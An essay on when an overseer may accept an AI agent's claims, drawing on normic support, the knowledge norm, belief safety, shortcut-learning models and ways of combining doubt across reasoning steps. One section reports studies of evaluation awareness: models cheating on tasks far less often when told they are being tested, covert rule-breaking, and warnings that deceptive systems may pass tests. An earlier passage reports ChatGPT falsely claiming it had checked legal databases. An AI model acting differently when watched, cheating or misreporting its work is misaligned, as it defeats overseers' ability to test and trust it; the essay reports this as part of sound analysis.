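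The ranking gives the same result. If the overseer learns that the notice period or the notice date is wrong, rank 1 is ruled out and rank 2 becomes the most normal. In rank 2 the date is wrong and the period is right, so the overseer drops the date and keeps the period. The period's support falls from degree 2 to degree 1, so further evidence against it could overturn it more easily.

Smith accepts that if one of several equally supported claims is false, none of them should be believed. For example, if one of the cereal boxes on a supermarket shelf is empty and they all look alike, a shopper should not believe of any particular box that it contains cereal. He says the same about the eye exam if the answers are equally well supported, but he doubts that they would be, since some letters and numbers are easier to confuse than others. The judge's convictions are even less likely to rest on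 equally strong evidence.

This reply works well for a report with varied sources, because an overseer who learns of an error can stop relying on the agent's unsourced summaries and keep the exact quotations. It works less well when many claims come from the same process. Suppose 150 of the 200 claims tie for the weakest support, and the overseer learns that the report contains exactly one error. The overseer can then accept none of the 150, although each could still be more than 99% likely to be true.

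News of an error may even have raised the probability of the remaining claims, since two errors were expected. Francesco Praolini has made a similar objection to Smith. Smith answers that someone who accepts closure was already entitled to believe that there were no errors, so learning of one is bad news. An overseer who had estimated the error rate would see it as good news, and the estimate is the better guide to how far to trust the remaining claims.

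Marvin Backes raised the related worry that normic support is too easily lost. Helen, who is allergic to peanuts, buys a brownie labelled "peanut free" and then reads that a supplier has accidentally released one bag of contaminated flour. If the label were wrong, the error would now need no further explanation, although any of the flour is very unlikely to have reached her brownie. Smith agrees that she loses her justification, and points out that food companies recall whole product lines over a few contaminated items.

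He disagrees about a second case. Helen owns an apartment in New York and reads that a fire has destroyed an apartment in the city. If hers has sprinklers and safe wiring, it is more normal for the fire to have been in another apartment, so her belief keeps its support.

An overseer could face the same question if it learned that a software fault had corrupted a few of the 10,000 files that an agent searched. A quotation from a file that was as likely as any other to be corrupted would lose its normic support, however small that likelihood was. If the file was in a separate archive that the fault was less likely to reach, the quotation would keep its support. Under the threshold rule, learning of the fault would only slightly change the claim's probability, which matters only if the claim was close to the threshold or a mistake would be very harmful.

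### Accepting a claim while admitting ignorance of it

Littlejohn and Dutant's other objection is that Smith's rules sometimes justify believing statements like "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". Philosophers call these Moorean absurdities, after G. E. Moore. Such a statement can be true, since dogs might bark without the speaker's knowing it, but believing it seems irrational.

Their argument starts from evidence that supports a claim without supporting the further claim that the person knows it. They think this can happen when someone glances at a clock with no markings and forms a belief about roughly where the hand is. The claim is true in all the situations ranked most normal, but in some of them the person doesn't know it. If the person then learns that they don't know it, this rules out the situations in which they do, but the claim is still true in all the most normal ones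 that remain. The enlarged evidence therefore supports both the claim and the person's ignorance of it. By closure, it also supports the conjunction of the two.

Smith could avoid this by holding that whatever supports a claim also supports the person's knowing it, but Littlejohn and Dutant think the clock example shows that this principle is too strong. Requiring all evidence to be knowledge wouldn't help either, because people can know that they don't know something. Smith's 2020 article answers the eye exam example but doesn't discuss this objection.

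The objection is less serious for acceptance than for belief. An overseer can sensibly set a calendar reminder for 30 May while admitting that they don't know the notice period ends then. It would be much stranger to write to the supplier, "The notice period ends on 30 May, but we don't know that it does." If an overseer should assert only what they know, normic support is not enough to justify stating the date to the supplier. Littlejohn and Dutant conclude that normality belongs in an account of knowledge, and that justification should be defined by its connection to knowledge.

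## Accepting a claim when one is in a position to know it

In 1968 the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared learning from a newspaper with reasoning from the odds of a lottery. Someone who reads that a football team lost can come to know it, although newspapers sometimes print mistakes. But a person with one ticket in a very large lottery doesn't know that it will lose, even if the ticket is more likely to lose than the newspaper report is to be true. Littlejohn and Dutant observe that this looks paradoxical, because the less probable claim is easier to know.

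Timothy Williamson defended the knowledge norm, the view that a person should believe a claim only if they know it. Others have proposed the same requirement for acting on a claim and for ending an inquiry into it. An overseer who accepts a claim does both, so the norm applies to acceptance at least as naturally as to belief. A person is in a position to know a claim when they have everything they need to know it, except perhaps the belief. For example, an overseer with a signed supply agreement open at the right page is in a position to know the notice period before reading it.

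### Beliefs that could easily have been false

A belief can be true and based on good evidence without being knowledge. Suppose someone reads 8:14 on a clock that stopped days ago, and it happens to be 8:14. Their belief is true, and clocks are normally good evidence of the time, but they don't know the time. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963.

One popular explanation is that the belief isn't safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. If the person had looked a minute later, they would still have believed that it was 8:14 and been wrong. More precisely, a belief is safe if it is true in every nearby situation in which the person forms it in the same way. A possible situation is nearby if it differs from the actual one by less than some limit.

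Safety depends on the surroundings as well as the evidence. In an example of Alvin Goldman's, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns. The driver has heard nothing about the façades, so seeing the barn gives normic support to the belief that it is a barn. But the driver could easily have been looking at a façade, so the belief isn't safe.

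An agent could correctly report that a supply agreement has a ninety-day notice period either by reading the clause or by assuming ninety because most of the company's agreements have that period. If the clause had said sixty days, the agent that read it would have reported sixty, but the agent that assumed would still have reported ninety. An overseer who relies on the assumption is right only by luck, like someone who reads a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time.

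### A model that was right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, makes knowledge the standard for trusting AI models. Trusting a model here means treating its output as enough reason to believe something without further inquiry. If people should believe only what they know, they should trust a model only when they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. A highly accurate model may not meet this standard, because it can be accurate for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to detect.

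Vandenburgh's main example draws on research by DeGrave and colleagues in 2021. A hospital trains a model on public chest X-rays to detect Covid-19. Scans of patients with Covid come from one collection and scans of patients without it from another. The collections differ in ways that have nothing to do with the disease, such as the amount of space above patients' shoulders. The model learns these differences and does extremely well in testing, partly because they indicate which collection an image came from.

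A correct diagnosis from this model resembles a correct reading from a stopped clock, but Vandenburgh points out that reading a clock is a good method that fails in an unlucky setting, whereas luck is part of the model's method. Relying on the model is therefore more like relying on the Blue Bus company's market share. This is clearest when a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have it, a model that tells everyone they are healthy is right 98% of the time, but it would have told the healthy patients the same thing if they had been ill.

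### Gathering evidence of safety

Researchers can use several existing techniques to check whether a model's outputs are safe. Interpretability methods estimate which parts of an image most influenced a model's verdict. In a chest scan, it is reassuring if they highlight the lungs rather than the area above the shoulders. But these methods may misdescribe what the model is doing, and users may not know which features ought to matter. Vandenburgh therefore suggests using them to look for situations where the model would make mistakes. DeGrave and colleagues made images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' scans and found that the model did worse on them.

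Researchers can test for causal shortcuts in a similar way. A model relies on a shortcut when its verdict depends on something that merely tends to accompany the feature it is meant to detect. For example, a model may identify gulls partly by the water behind them. A researcher can test this by keeping the water and replacing the gull with a warbler. If the model still reports a gull, its correct identifications against water were unsafe.

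However, a model can use an irrelevant feature and still be safe. In Vandenburgh's example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. It has to report x, and y is irrelevant. The model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the answer is correct whatever y is. An interpretability method could still rightly show that y affects the calculation. A suspicious explanation is therefore a reason to test a model further, but it doesn't settle whether the model's outputs are safe.

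Safety can also change when a model moves to a new setting. Suppose a model distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if it is probable enough, given the model's output. Say the cut-off is 1 in 20. If SARS patients account for 1 in 500 positive verdicts at one hospital and 1 in 5 at another, positive verdicts are safe at the first hospital but unsafe at the second, even for patients who really have Covid. A correct positive verdict can therefore give knowledge at the first hospital but not at the second.

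Vandenburgh doesn't require a model to withstand every attempt to fool it. Researchers have changed a model's output by altering a single pixel, but skilled liars can fool people too, and people still learn from honest witnesses. How much a model's vulnerability matters depends on how likely an attack is where people use the model. An overseer has more reason to worry about planted documents if the agent reads files from the other side of a dispute than if it reads only the company's own archive.

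Vandenburgh mainly discusses classification models, and warns that these techniques may be inadequate for models that generate text. An overseer can still adapt the idea to the supply agreement by giving the agent a copy with the notice period changed to sixty days. If the agent still reports ninety, its original answer was unsafe. If it reports sixty, it probably read the clause. It could still have missed a later amendment, which the overseer can test for by adding one to the files.

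### Whether a good track record is enough

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a less demanding standard, computational reliabilism, in 2018. It builds on Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. By this standard, people can trust a system whose workings nobody understands if they have good evidence that it is reliable, such as a history of successful use, robustness in tests and the support of experts in the field. According to Vandenburgh, reliabilists treat an odd interpretability result as a problem only if it is a sign that the system is unreliable in practice.

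Reliabilists care about a model's accuracy in use, which is often lower than its accuracy in testing. If the Covid model did badly at the hospital, they would reject it too. The harder case is a model that nobody can interpret but that is very accurate in use.

Suppose staff at a hospital X-ray the sickest patients in bed and everyone else standing up. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have the disease and are in bed, 490 are healthy and standing, and 10 are healthy but in bed, perhaps with a broken leg. The diagnostic model has learned to recognise scans taken in bed and reports the disease in exactly those 510 patients, so it is right about 99% of the 1,000. The hospital may rely on the model under computational reliabilism but not under Vandenburgh's account, because the model would have given each of the 500 patients with the disease the same diagnosis even if they had not had it.

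For a hospital that has to make 1,000 more decisions about similar patients, the track record is the better guide. The model will make about 10 mistakes however it works, and replacing it with a method that makes 50 would harm patients. But the model is wrong about every healthy patient in bed, so a doctor should not apply the 99% figure to a patient in bed. And if the hospital starts scanning everyone in bed, the model will report the disease in all 1,000 patients and be right about only half. Reliabilists can accept both points by asking for a separate record for patients in bed and a new one after the change. The safety condition helps the hospital see, before the mistakes accumulate, that it needs those records.

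The two views can also agree about an opaque model. If another model has the same 99% record because it responds to lung damage, its users may be in a position to know that its diagnoses are correct, even though nobody can explain how it reaches them. The two models would usually give the same diagnoses, so the hospital would learn more about how they differ from the 10 healthy patients in bed than from the other 990.

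### Accepting what one would probably know

The strict knowledge norm is difficult for an overseer to follow. If two of the agent's 200 claims are false, the norm forbids accepting those two, but the overseer can't tell which they are. Jonathan Sutton accepted this consequence in 2007 by equating justified belief with knowledge. Critics call such views "too externalist" because they treat two beliefs differently even when the believer can't tell them apart.

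Littlejohn and Dutant describe three ways to tie justification to knowledge while allowing some justified beliefs to be false. On the first, a belief is justified if someone with the same inner life could know it. On the second, it is justified if the believer isn't in a position to know that they don't know it. The third, which is graded, is the most useful for an overseer. It allows a person to believe a claim when their evidence makes it sufficiently probable that they are in a position to know it.

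The probability that the overseer is in a position to know a claim can't be higher than the probability that the claim is true, because nobody can know something false. The difference between the two is the chance of being right by luck. Suppose two agents each make claims that are true 99% of the time. The first reads the source properly for 97% of its claims and guesses correctly for 2%. The second reads the source properly for 60% and guesses correctly for 39%. If the overseer can't tell which claims are guesses, its probability of being in a position to know a claim is 0.97 with the first agent and 0.60 with the second. With a threshold of 0.95, the overseer may accept the first agent's claims but not the second's.

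The graded version also separates the preface paradox from the lottery. Littlejohn and Dutant use an example in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which prisoner took no part. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to have taken part, but nobody is in a position to know that any particular prisoner did. In the eye exam from their case against Smith, if there are 100 answers and the doctor reports exactly one mistake, each answer is also 99% likely to be right, but the patient saw each character clearly and may well know the 99 correct answers.

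| Claim | Probability that it is true | Probability of being in a position to know it |
|---|---|---|
| This ticket, one of 100 in a fair lottery, will lose | 0.99 | Close to 0 |
| This prisoner took part in the attack | 0.99 | Close to 0 |
| This answer in the eye exam is right | 0.99 | Up to 0.99 |
| All 100 answers in the eye exam are right, if the doctor's report is correct | 0 | 0 |

On this account, an overseer who learns that the agent's report contains exactly one error can keep accepting every claim that has good separate evidence. On Smith's account, the overseer would have to give up all the claims that tie for the weakest support. The first result depends on the disputed assumption that a patient who learns of one mistake still knows the other answers. Littlejohn and Dutant find this plausible but don't argue for it at length. The safety condition offers some support, because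 a patient who saw a large, clear "E" could not easily have been wrong about it, even if they misread another slide.

The account also explains why it would be odd to give the supplier a deadline while admitting that one doesn't know it. Nobody can know a claim and know that they don't know it, so the probability of being in a position to know both is zero.

Littlejohn and Dutant acknowledge a drawback of the graded version. Williamson argued that someone can know a claim even when their evidence makes it improbable that they know it. The glance at the unmarked clock may be an example. If such cases exist, the graded version sometimes forbids believing what one knows. Littlejohn has gone back and forth between the graded version and the strict norm.

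The threshold is also hard to choose because an overseer may lose nothing by relying on a lucky guess. Littlejohn and Dutant suggest that, in criminal cases, the threshold reflects how bad it is to jail someone whose guilt is unknown compared with releasing someone whose guilt is known. That makes sense if convicting a guilty person on a lucky guess is itself wrong. But a termination letter based on a lucky guess saves the company the same £50,000 as one based on knowledge. At a probability of 0.99, sending it is worth £40,000 on average with either agent. An overseer with one letter to send and no affordable check therefore has no financial reason to prefer the first agent. The difference between the agents matters more when other people will reuse the claim, or when the agent will later read agreements that don't follow the usual pattern, because the second agent's guesses may then stop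 being correct.

### Whether deduction preserves knowledge

Williamson (*Knowledge and Its Limits*, 2000) and John Hawthorne (*Knowledge and Lotteries*, 2004; not the James Hawthorne who wrote with Bovens) defend a version of closure for knowledge. Roughly, if someone competently deduces a conclusion from several premises, and knows those premises throughout, they come to know the conclusion. Without closure, deduction would be a poor way to extend knowledge. It would also be strange to say that someone knows the notice period is ninety days and knows it began on 1 March, but doesn't know that both are true.

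The strict definition of safety supports this principle, because if each premise is true in every nearby situation, so is their conjunction. But the argument depends on treating some risks of error as remote enough to ignore. Each claim in the agent's report has a 1% chance of being false. If that makes an error a nearby possibility, the overseer doesn't know any of the 200 claims. If it doesn't, and all 200 claims happen to be true, the overseer could know that the report contains no errors, even though the probability of an error-free report was only 13%.

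A looser definition would count a belief as safe if it is false in only a small share of nearby situations. Closure then fails, because many small shares can add up to a large one. Vandenburgh's probability cut-off has a different problem with long reports. With a cut-off of 1 in 20, the possibility that a given claim is false is remote, but the possibility that at least one of the 200 is false has a probability of 87%, so it is nearby. Whether the conjunction is safe therefore depends on how the overseer divides up the possibilities, as it does under Levi's and Leitgeb's rules.

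Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk* (2008) that closure is a problem even for deductions from a single premise, not only for those that combine several. Deduction is itself fallible, so someone who makes a long series of deductions from one premise takes a small risk at each step. She concluded that the strongest argument against closure for many premises counts equally against closure for one, so philosophers must either reject both principles or revise both. Similarly, an overseer who has personally confirmed the text of the supply agreement and asks an agent to reason from it alone still has to worry about mistakes in the agent's reasoning.

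Williamson replied in *Probability and Danger* (2009) that safety depends on which errors are close, not on how probable error is overall, and that in extreme cases people know things that were objectively improbable. This view keeps closure and avoids scepticism, but it gives an overseer little practical help. Before checking, the overseer can't tell a report whose claims are all true from the 87% of similar reports that contain an error.

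Under the graded version, the overseer can agree with Williamson about knowledge without accepting long conjunctions. Even if deduction always preserves knowledge, the overseer is at most 13% likely to know all 200 claims, and at most 67% likely to know all 40 steps behind the main conclusion. Short deductions do better, as they do under the threshold rule. If deduction does preserve knowledge, an overseer who is 99% likely to know each of five premises is at least 95% likely to be in a position to know what follows from them.

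### Why familiar checks work badly on chatbots

To use any of these standards, an overseer needs a way to tell whether a particular output is likely to be knowledge. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers five methods people use to judge unfamiliar sources online and finds that each fails or misleads when the source is a chatbot.

When deciding whether to accept a claim, people often begin with the source's authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot has none, because it produces text from patterns in earlier text without regard to whether it is true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

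Readers also judge claims by their style. People who can write like physicists usually know some physics, because they learned the language while learning the subject. A language model can learn the language separately, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that it knows physics. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, add that smooth, humanlike conversation can encourage unwarranted trust. When one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the Mona Lisa was painted, it answered 1802, while Google's search engine gave 1503.

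Checking whether a chatbot's claims are plausible is useful mainly for ruling some out. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known label in the philosophy of science, and it named William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the proponents. The thesis's name alone shows that this is wrong. But a plausible answer gives little reason to believe it when the chatbot would have worded a guess the same way.

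A more careful reader might test a source on questions they can already answer, which Magnus calls calibration, in a different sense from the usual one. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if an expert could answer only the questions that the reader already could. The test can fail with ChatGPT, which gave quite a good description of the well-known argument behind the thesis and then got the thesis itself badly wrong. Earlier answers in a conversation can even prompt a false one, since ChatGPT had replied that it knew nothing about the thesis when Magnus asked about it first.

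The last method is to consult several sources. Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little in Magnus's view. Someone who also consults traditional sources might as well have started with them.

Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and parts of the argument apply less well to an agent that opens files, searches databases and quotes what it finds. An overseer can check such an agent's quotation against the agreement and learn the notice period from the agreement itself, without deciding whether the agent has authority. The warnings about style and familiar questions still apply to the agent's own interpretations. An overseer who confirms 50 dates has learned little about whether the agent can interpret an ambiguous clause.

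### When a system recognises a test

If ordinary checks are unreliable, an overseer may prefer to test a system directly and rely on the results. But AI systems increasingly recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports findings from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

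A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to look for a connection. Investigators examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

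Other experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can change one model's behaviour and make little difference to another's. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same statement, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* describes a 2025 experiment on OpenAI models in which researchers edited signs of test awareness out of the models' written reasoning. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking the rules, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

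*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model may therefore do poorly on a test because it guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

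These findings are as much a problem for reliabilists as for defenders of the knowledge norm. Reliabilism requires a system to be accurate where it is used, and a system that recognises tests may behave differently in use, however many tests it has passed. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a system capable of deception could appear harmless in testing and then change its behaviour after release. It argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings to guard against this.

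The experiments measured conduct such as cheating, not the accuracy of factual claims, so they apply less directly to a report on a supply agreement. But if a system took more care when it suspected a test, its overseer would underestimate its error rate. If 1% of an agent's claims were false in tests and 3% in ordinary work, a 200-claim report would contain six errors on average instead of two. If the 3% rate applied to the claim about the notice period, sending the termination letter unchecked would be worth £20,000 on average, half of what the overseer had calculated.

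Developers partly address this by observing models outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. An overseer can more simply wait until the agent has finished an ordinary report, then check claims chosen at random. The agent can't take special care over those claims, because nobody has chosen them when it writes the report. Changing the notice period in a copy of the agreement is harder to conceal, because the agent may notice that other files still refer to ninety days and recognise the test.

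## How doubt adds up along a chain of reasoning

The agent's main conclusion, that the company can leave the supply agreement early without penalty, depends on 40 claims, each with a 1% probability of being false. Probability theory limits how much doubt they can create about the conclusion. In a valid argument, one whose premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. This is Adams's theorem, after the philosopher Ernest Adams, who first recognised the limit's importance for logic in 1966.

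Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof:

1. Suppose a valid argument has one premise. The conclusion is true in every possibility in which the premise is true, so it is at least as probable as the premise and no more uncertain.
2. An argument with several premises is equivalent to an argument with one premise, their conjunction.
3. The conjunction of A and B is false if A is false, B is false or both are. Adding the uncertainties of A and B covers all these possibilities, and counts the ones where both are false twice. The uncertainty of the conjunction is therefore at most the sum. Adding premises one at a time extends the result to any number of them.

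Edgington illustrates the third step with a matchbox. Two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a box of length 1, must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

The theorem applies only to valid arguments. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher test mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. To be consistent, they must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if they are 90% sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, they can consistently assign any probability to Mary beating Sue. An agent's argument has the same problem if it leaves out a step. The overseer can make the argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion", but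 must then count the uncertainty of that premise too.

### Three estimates for the same 40 steps

If each of 40 premises has an uncertainty of 1%, Adams's theorem limits the uncertainty of the conclusion to 40%. Two other rules give lower figures for the chance that at least one premise is false.

| Rule | Chance that at least one of the 40 is false | When the figure is exact | Account of acceptance that favours the rule |
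|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the doubts | 40% | No two steps are ever false together | Threshold rule, if the overseer doesn't know how the errors are related |
| Product of the probabilities | 33% | Errors are independent | Threshold rule, if independence is plausible |
| Weakest step | 1% | The steps are all true or all false | Normic support |

The sum would be exact if one of the company's 100 files were corrupted, each file was equally likely to be the corrupted one, and each step relied on a different file. The weakest-step figure would be exact if the agent took all 40 claims from one page and read either the right page or the wrong one. Most chains fall between these two cases. If the claims came from ten pages, four from each, and misreading a page made all four of its claims false, the chance of a false step would be about 10%, assuming the agent's misreadings were independent.

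Normic support measures how abnormal an error would be, so it favours judging a chain by its weakest step. An overseer who treats the 1% as a probability assumes that the errors all occur together. Under the strict knowledge norm, there are no doubts to add, provided that deduction preserves knowledge. Under the graded version, the overseer adds up the chances of not being in a position to know each premise.

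People's intuitions about how doubt adds up are unreliable. *Reasoning from uncertain premises* describes an experiment in which 40 adults judged how likely a conclusion was, given two uncertain premises. Most often they rated it as likely as the weaker premise or less likely, but individuals were inconsistent across problems. Giving the conclusion the weaker premise's likelihood makes little difference with two premises that are each 99% likely, but with 40 such premises it could lead an overseer to treat a 33% chance of a false step as 1%.

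The product can also be a safe estimate when errors are not independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) shows that if each step has at least a 99% chance of being right when all the earlier steps are right, the chance that all 40 are right is at least 0.99^40, or about 67%. Errors that follow a mistake don't affect this figure, because the chain already contains a false step. To use this result, an overseer has to measure the error rate on steps that follow correct work.

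Adding the steps' error rates is a simpler and slightly more cautious way to make the same estimate. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum as an approximation for questions that a model has to answer in several stages. For the agent's chain, the sum gives a 60% chance of no false steps instead of 67%. The difference almost disappears when the steps are very reliable. For the 40 steps to meet the 0.95 threshold for the termination letter, the product rule requires an error rate of about 1 in 780 per step, and the sum rule requires 1 in 800.

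With enough premises, the sum of the doubts stops being informative. Adams and Levine point out that the lottery paradox depends on having many premises. With 100 tickets, the doubts add up to 100%, and the conclusion that every ticket will lose is certain to be false. The doubts about the 200 claims in the agent's report add up to 200%, but the product still gives an 87% chance of at least one error.

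### Scoring a solution by its steps

AI researchers have had to choose between these rules when using process reward models, which score each step of a solution that another model has written, usually to a mathematics problem. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N solutions and returns the one with the highest overall score, so it needs a rule for combining the step scores. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum and got comparable results, according to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024).

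The choice made little difference even though the two rules give 67% and 99% for the agent's chain. Best-of-N selection depends only on which solution ranks highest, and one very low step score puts a solution near the bottom under either rule. Researchers have also used the average and the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The table applies four rules to three invented solutions.

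| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps at 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 steps at 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 39 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The short solution scores higher than the long one under the product but lower under the other rules. The bad step in the third solution barely lowers its average. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers the average, the minimum and a simpler rule that uses only the last step's score.

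Using only the last score makes sense for some models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that the product and the minimum are both reasonable if each score is the probability that the step is correct. But some developers train their models to estimate the probability of reaching the right final answer from each step. Each score then already reflects the work so far, so multiplying the scores would count the same doubts repeatedly. For these models, the last score performed significantly better than the product or the minimum. The opposite was true when people or a language model had judged the individual steps in the training data.

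By 2026, researchers had not settled on one rule for combining the scores of individual steps into a score for the whole chain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for models that give other kinds of scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean and compares it with alternatives such as how far a solution gets before its first error.

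*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how the rule for combining step scores affects which solution is selected when one has a missing step. In each set of 32 solutions to a mathematics problem, Zheng replaced one solution with a copy of another that lacked a necessary step but gave the same final answer. This changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two problem collections, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Deleting a step tends to raise the product because it removes a factor below 1.

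This instability had little effect on how many answers were right. On 500 unedited sets from one collection, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean of a Qwen model's scores selected different solutions 216 times. The product's selections gave the right answer 372 times and the geometric mean's 369 times.

An overseer needs one number for ranking arguments and another for deciding whether to accept them. The geometric mean lets an overseer compare solutions of different lengths fairly, but it gives the agent's 40-step chain a score of 0.99. An overseer who compared that score with the 0.95 threshold would accept an argument with a 67% chance of being sound. The product of the step scores is closer to what the threshold rule requires, provided that the scores are accurate probabilities and the argument includes every step. An agent that leaves out a doubtful step gets a higher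 product even though its argument is no more likely to be sound.

### When a false step leaves the conclusion standing

Zheng's edited solutions could still have the right answers even though their arguments had gaps. Because a conclusion can be true when a step towards it is false, an overseer can doubt the steps much more than the conclusion. For example, if the agent writes that the company gave notice on 1 March when it really gave notice on 28 February, the agreement ends a day earlier than the agent said, but the company can still leave.

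Finding a false step in an argument is also different from finding evidence against its conclusion. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican compares two kinds of chain. A gambler with an accumulator bet wins only if every prediction comes true, so adding predictions makes a loss more likely. When a message passes from person to person, each extra person makes the report less trustworthy, but an untrustworthy report is no reason to think its content is false. The agent's argument is more like the message. If one of its steps is false, the overseer is left with whatever other evidence there is about the penalty.

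Checks along the way can stop errors before they reach the conclusion. Suppose a check on each step catches 80% of the agent's errors, and the agent corrects every error it catches. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance that all 40 steps are right rises from 67% to about 92%.

Liu and colleagues analyse a system that retries a step until some version passes a check. Extra attempts raise the chance that some version will pass, but not the chance that a passing version is right. In their hypothetical example of a 100-step task, the check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 1 in 5,000 of the results it passes is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system has a more than 95% chance of completing every step correctly, and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1 in 100 of the passing results were wrong, the guaranteed chance of completing every step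 correctly would fall below 37%, even with unlimited attempts.

An overseer can also look for a second argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the agent finds a later letter in which the supplier gave up its right to a penalty, and builds a separate ten-step argument on it, with each step 99% likely to be true. This argument is about 90% likely to be sound, and the original 67%, so neither reaches the 95% threshold for the termination letter. But if their errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.33 × 0.10, or about 3%, so the conclusion is at least about 97% likely to be true and the overseer could accept it.

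This calculation fails if the arguments share steps. Suppose both arguments include the same five steps, one of which is the claim that the signed agreement is still in force. An error in any of those five would make both arguments unsound.

| Situation | Chance that at least one argument is sound |
|---|---|
| The arguments share no steps | 96.8% |
| They share five steps | 93.7% |
| They share five steps, and the overseer confirms those five | 98.5% |
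| They share five steps, and the overseer confirms five others in the longer argument | 93.9% |

If the two arguments share five steps, the chance falls below the threshold, but confirming those five steps raises it well above. Confirming five steps that appear only in the longer argument barely raises it. Before the overseer found the second argument, all 40 steps of the first were equally worth checking.

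### Hume's regress of doubts

In "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argues that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes when they apply them. Someone who works out a long calculation or proof should therefore consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before and how difficult the question is. They can be confident of the result but not certain, so Hume concludes that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

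Hume observes that mathematicians become more confident in a proof each time they go over it, and more confident still when their friends and then other scholars approve it. The way merchants structure their accounts gives them more security than the accountant's skill alone could. Both practices add redundancy, as the agent's second argument does.

Hume also argues that if every addition of two numbers were certain, a long sum would be certain too, since it consists of such additions. Because nobody is certain of a long sum, even a single addition must be open to some doubt. Adams's theorem implies that if a total reached by 100 additions has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least one of those additions must have at least a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

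The second, more radical part of Hume's argument is that someone who estimates how reliable their reasoning is may be wrong about that too, and so should add a further doubt. Their judgement of that doubt is also fallible, so they should add another, and so on without end. Hume thought each new doubt must weaken the original belief, until nothing remains of it. He found no mistake in this reasoning, but he thought nobody could live by it, because after the first or second judgement the mind has to strain to go on, and further doubts lose their influence.

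The main reply is that an estimate of one's own errors can just as easily be too pessimistic as too optimistic. In an example from Millican's *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25* (2025), someone who solves about 95% of quadratic equations correctly is 95% confident in a new solution. Realising that the 95% may itself be wrong gives them no reason to lower it. Suppose an overseer thinks an agent's accuracy is equally likely to be 93% or 97%. The probability that its next claim is true is still 95%, the average of the two. If the overseer's past estimates had usually been too high, that would be a good reason to lower this one, but Hume's regress doesn't depend on such evidence.

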